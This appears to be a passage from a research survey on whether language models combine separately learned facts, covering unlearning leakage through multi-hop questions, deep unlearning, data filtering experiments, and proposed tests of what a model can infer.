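A tester can establish that a model knows each fact without ever asking it to combine them. The four single questions would miss Carla's conflict of interest in this way. Large models sometimes combine facts without writing the steps, as Gemini 3 Pro did on 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, so testers can't assume that a model can't make a combination they haven't tested.

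A model can also learn a conclusion that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 often identified a hidden city as Paris from its distances to other places. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found that harmless details from one man's life led a model to take on his identity. A tester who takes questions from the training documents won't ask about such conclusions.

Finally, a network may learn single facts without being able to combine them. The networks trained by Karmim and colleagues had learned nearly all the single facts but almost never combined them for people who hadn't appeared in the composed training text. A single-fact score would greatly overstate what these networks could do with those facts.

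Untested or unstated conclusions are the main concern when trying to show that a model lacks knowledge, but when relying on what the model knows, the greater risk is that it won't combine the facts.

### What survives when a model forgets a fact

Unlearning is a direct way to study these mistakes, because researchers remove a fact on purpose and can check whether its consequences disappear too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still knows that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily deduce the forgotten fact.

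Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, carried out the first multi-hop test of unlearning. They took questions with two to four hops from MQuAKE, the knowledge-editing benchmark, and made models forget one of the facts that each question needs. A model that no longer knows who runs Tesla, for instance, should also be unable to say where Tesla's chief executive was born. Simply training the models against the forgotten facts ruined them, so the researchers also trained them on facts they were supposed to keep. These are the results for one of the three methods, with the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first:

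| | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts, before unlearning | 99% | 89% |
| Forgotten facts, after | 67% | 37% |
| Multi-hop questions that need them, before | 98% | 81% |
| Multi-hop questions that need them, after | 90% | 89% |

If every multi-hop question had depended on its forgotten fact, accuracy would have fallen in proportion, to about 66% for Llama and 33% for Phi. Llama's score fell only slightly, and Phi's rose. Phi also improved on multi-hop questions that used no forgotten facts, so the extra training probably made it better at multi-hop questions in general.

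The ranking measure is lenient. Even before unlearning, Llama's written answers to the multi-hop questions had an overlap score of only 29% with the correct answers. Unlearning barely changed that score but lowered the score for the forgotten single facts from 58% to 51%, so the stricter overlap measure shows the same pattern.

It is less clear how the models still reached the answers. Unlearning may have stopped them from answering the direct question but left the fact available as a step towards another answer. Or the models may never have used the fact, because they had memorised a link between Tesla and the birthplace of its chief executive. Either way, a tester who asked only the direct questions would have overestimated how much the models had forgotten.

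Later results are more mixed. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured forgetting by the relative fall in accuracy,

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}},$$

for direct questions and for six kinds of multi-hop question. On ordinary chains, the models had forgotten less than on direct questions in ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, and more in the other eight. That is close to an even split, and doesn't support a general rule that chains leak more.

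But some forms of question leaked far more than others. One method removed 80% of Qwen 3 14B's accuracy on direct questions and 67% on chains, but its accuracy did not fall on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The result of a multi-hop test therefore depends on which forms of reasoning the test includes. *GONE* (2026), another recent benchmark, uses multi-hop chains from Wikidata.

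### Removing the supporting facts as well

Other researchers check whether the facts needed for a deduction are still in the model, without asking it to make the deduction. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) taught four models about an invented network of 100 people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. For example, "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" follows if Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

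To make a fact impossible to deduce, an unlearning method has to remove the fact itself and break every way of deriving it. Let $U$ be the facts that the method removed, and $U^*$ any smallest sufficient set, meaning one from which nothing can be left out. The researchers score the method by

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

If the model knew only those three facts, removing the statement about Camila's child and one of the other two facts would be enough. A method that removed only that statement would have a recall of one half.

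Wu and colleagues tried this with 55 facts, one at a time. The simplest method could remove just the target fact without much damage. But to reach a recall of 0.8, even the best combination of method and model kept only 77% of the other facts, so hiding one fact meant losing roughly 160 others. Other family relationships were damaged most, probably because they resemble the target fact.

The models in that study are now old, and the largest was Llama 3 8B, but a similar trade-off appears in newer ones. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B on relationships between Harry Potter characters. If a model forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it may still know that they have the same parents. For each model, they chose the 100 facts it knew with the most supporting paths, which are sets of other facts that together imply that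 fact.

They compared removing only the target with removing all the supporting facts their search had found, and with a compromise called a minimum cut. The cut is the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path in the search results, where a fact costs more if the model is more confident of it. A damage score of 0 means that the supporting paths are as strong as before, and 1 means that all of them are broken. The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods:

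| Facts removed | Qwen: damage to paths | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: damage to paths | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing only the target fact damaged many paths, so forgetting can spread to related facts unintentionally. Whether it does depends on the method. With LoRA training on Qwen, three of the five methods raised the model's average confidence in the supporting facts.

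A tester also has to find the supporting paths, which is hard when the entities that connect them don't appear in the model's answers. The researchers found valid paths for 76% of the targets by searching Gemma's answers. When they also used the Jacobian lens to read unnamed entities from Gemma's hidden states, the figure rose to 93%. Questions based only on a model's answers about a person would therefore miss some of the paths to a fact.

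Both studies show that the facts are still in the model, so a user can ask for them separately and make the deduction, or a model can make it if it can write out its steps. Neither study shows that a model would combine the facts in one forward pass.

### Inference after data filtering

Filtering removes material before the model learns it, so if the model still produces a filtered fact, the explanation can't simply be that unlearning failed to erase it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models trained from scratch on unfiltered pretraining data with models trained on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that aims to remove medical passages while keeping the model's knowledge of biology. But that knowledge might include the premises for a medical conclusion.

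The best test of what a model infers from the remaining data comes from chess. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small transformers on the move lists of games in which no check ever occurred. A player in check must deal with the attack on the king at once, and the training data contained no examples of this. The researchers then gave the networks the first check in each of up to 2,000 new games and looked at how they ranked the legal replies. The networks ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for networks trained on ordinary games.

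That comparison makes the filtered networks look better than they are, because it leaves out illegal moves. A harder test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where one move was legal in the first position and the other was legal in the second. A network that ignored the board could not get both positions right. The largest filtered network got both right in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for ordinary networks, so it had learned much of the rule about check but not all of it.

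The clues probably came from ordinary positions, since players also avoid moves that would expose their own king. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal removed the training signal from such positions, and their estimate of how much the rest of the data contributed to the skill fell by 63%. It fell by 19% or 33% when they removed other positions at random.

They also studied facts, training language models with 7 billion parameters on web text but giving them no practice at predicting the name of a capital city after a mention of its country. When they restored this practice late in training, the models reached the target accuracy with 1% to 2% of the tokens a new model would need. Learning a scrambled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one, so the models had evidently picked up something specific about which capital belongs to which country. However, the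 names were still in the text the models read, so this didn't test facts that were missing altogether.

Two models can score equally badly on single questions about a skill even when one is much closer to having it. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the floor on a withheld skill, the level reached without any direct training on it, to see which model in each pair would relearn the skill with less data. The models' scores predicted this correctly for 53% of pairs, little better than chance. How well an unfiltered model performed at the same stage of general progress predicted it correctly for 85%.

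Filtering still had a large effect. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models improved, even though it became easier to close. Nobody appears to have run the corresponding experiment with facts about people. It would involve removing chosen facts from the pretraining data, leaving the indirect evidence, and asking the model questions that depend on the missing facts.

### Whether the remaining pieces combine

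A model may fail to reach a conclusion that follows from what it knows. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three open models forget well-known algorithms, then gave them programming problems that call for those algorithms. The models could write out their reasoning, run code and receive feedback on failed attempts. For nine of the 20 algorithms, none of the models succeeded without hints in 128 attempts each. The models mostly recovered the simpler algorithms, and some of those successes may have come from knowledge that unlearning hadn't fully removed.

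With step-by-step hints, at least one model recovered every algorithm, so the models could carry out the individual steps. But they often could not find the right combination of steps, even with far more help than a single forward pass provides. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better.

The evidence on people and ordinary facts is also mixed. An obscure private person is probably like the people about whom Karmim and colleagues' networks failed to combine facts. But recent large models can link largely unrelated facts, so a developer who relies on a model's failure to combine facts may find that the next model can combine them.

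A model's failure to combine facts internally also offers little protection when it can write out its steps. Balesni and colleagues found that models that did no better than chance when answering directly did well on the same questions with a chain of thought. Most people use models in settings that allow some written reasoning, so when judging whether a model is ignorant of something, it is safer to assume that it can combine any facts it can state.

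### Tests that would help

Three kinds of test would tell a developer more than a longer list of single facts:

| Test | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions that join unrelated facts | the model has both facts and can combine them | it may lack a fact, or have both and not combine them |
| An invented fact joined to knowledge the model may have | the model has the suspected knowledge in a usable form | the invented fact may not work as a first hop |
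| Questions about a value that no document states | the model has inferred the value | it may use the value without being able to state it |

The first test could use chains like Greenblatt's, for example linking a panel member's home state to the number of counties in that state. The tester should also ask for each fact separately and account for lucky guesses. If the model fails when it must answer immediately but succeeds when it can write out the steps, it has the facts. If it fails both ways, lack of knowledge becomes the more likely explanation, though the wording of the question could still be the cause.

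When a model fails every question in a test, the number of questions limits how low a success rate we can infer. If the model would succeed on a proportion $p$ of such questions, the chance that it fails $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 300 failures out of 300 would suggest a success rate below about 1%. In a world with 50,000 two-hop chains, a 1% success rate would still mean 500 correct conclusions. The calculation applies only to questions like those in the sample, and a model that fails on obscure people may do well on famous ones.

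The second test adapts the semi-synthetic questions of Balesni and colleagues. Suppose a developer has tried to remove from a model the fact that Carla owes Bo a favour. A tester could fine-tune a copy of the model on the invented fact that someone called Zed shares an office with Carla, and then ask who Zed's office mate owes a favour. If the answer is Bo much more often than before the fine-tuning, the model must still connect Carla with him. To check that the connection is the favour, the tester could ask the same copy whom Zed's office mate is married to or works for. If the answer is Bo each time, the model has only a loose association between Carla and Bo.

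A failure on this test is weak evidence, because models in the original experiments correctly answered only about 20 of every 64 questions for which they could do both look-ups. At that rate, a model that has learned about the favour would fail a single question 69% of the time. Ten independent questions would all fail only about 2% of the time, but ten questions about Carla are not independent, because one weakness in the model's representation of her could make them all fail. The tester should therefore include other people who are about as obscure as Carla and whose facts the model has certainly learned. If the method works for them but fails for Carla, the failure is much stronger evidence.

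The third test is easiest when the experimenters write the documents and know the hidden value. They could write minutes in which Carla gives way to Bo in 80% of their disagreements, without ever stating the percentage, and train a model on them. They could then ask the model for the percentage, but it may have learned the value without being able to put it into words. When Atkinson and colleagues trained a model on characters' choices, it learned to choose well long before it could describe the preferences behind them. So the experimenters should also ask the model to predict how Carla will vote in a new dispute. If it fails both tests, it probably hasn't inferred the value from those documents, though it might do so with more of them or after longer training.

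### Social knowledge

None of the published experiments on latent composition seems to test social understanding directly. The closest ones require networks to look up a person's spouse or friend, or a person's father or teacher in the work that Yao and colleagues build on. A network can treat these relations as arbitrary labels. In the text that Karmim and colleagues invented, a person's friend need not name that person as a friend in return. If the researchers had swapped the words "friend" and "enemy" throughout the training text, the networks would have had the same problem to solve.

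Tests of social reasoning usually put the relevant facts in the prompt. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses short passages in which a character may have a false belief about where an object is. The larger OLMo 2 models got better at predicting where the character would look only late in pretraining. The passage contained everything the models needed to know about the character, so they didn't have to recall facts they had learned separately.

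In a direct test using the grants panel, experimenters could put the four facts in separate training documents and ask whether Carla should help decide on Ana's application. In a second version, Carla would sit on a different panel, and in a third she would owe the favour to someone with no connection to Ana. A model that objected to Carla's involvement only in the original version would have combined the facts and understood why they mattered. If a model failed, the experimenters could put all four facts in the prompt to find out whether it lacked the social understanding or could not combine the facts.
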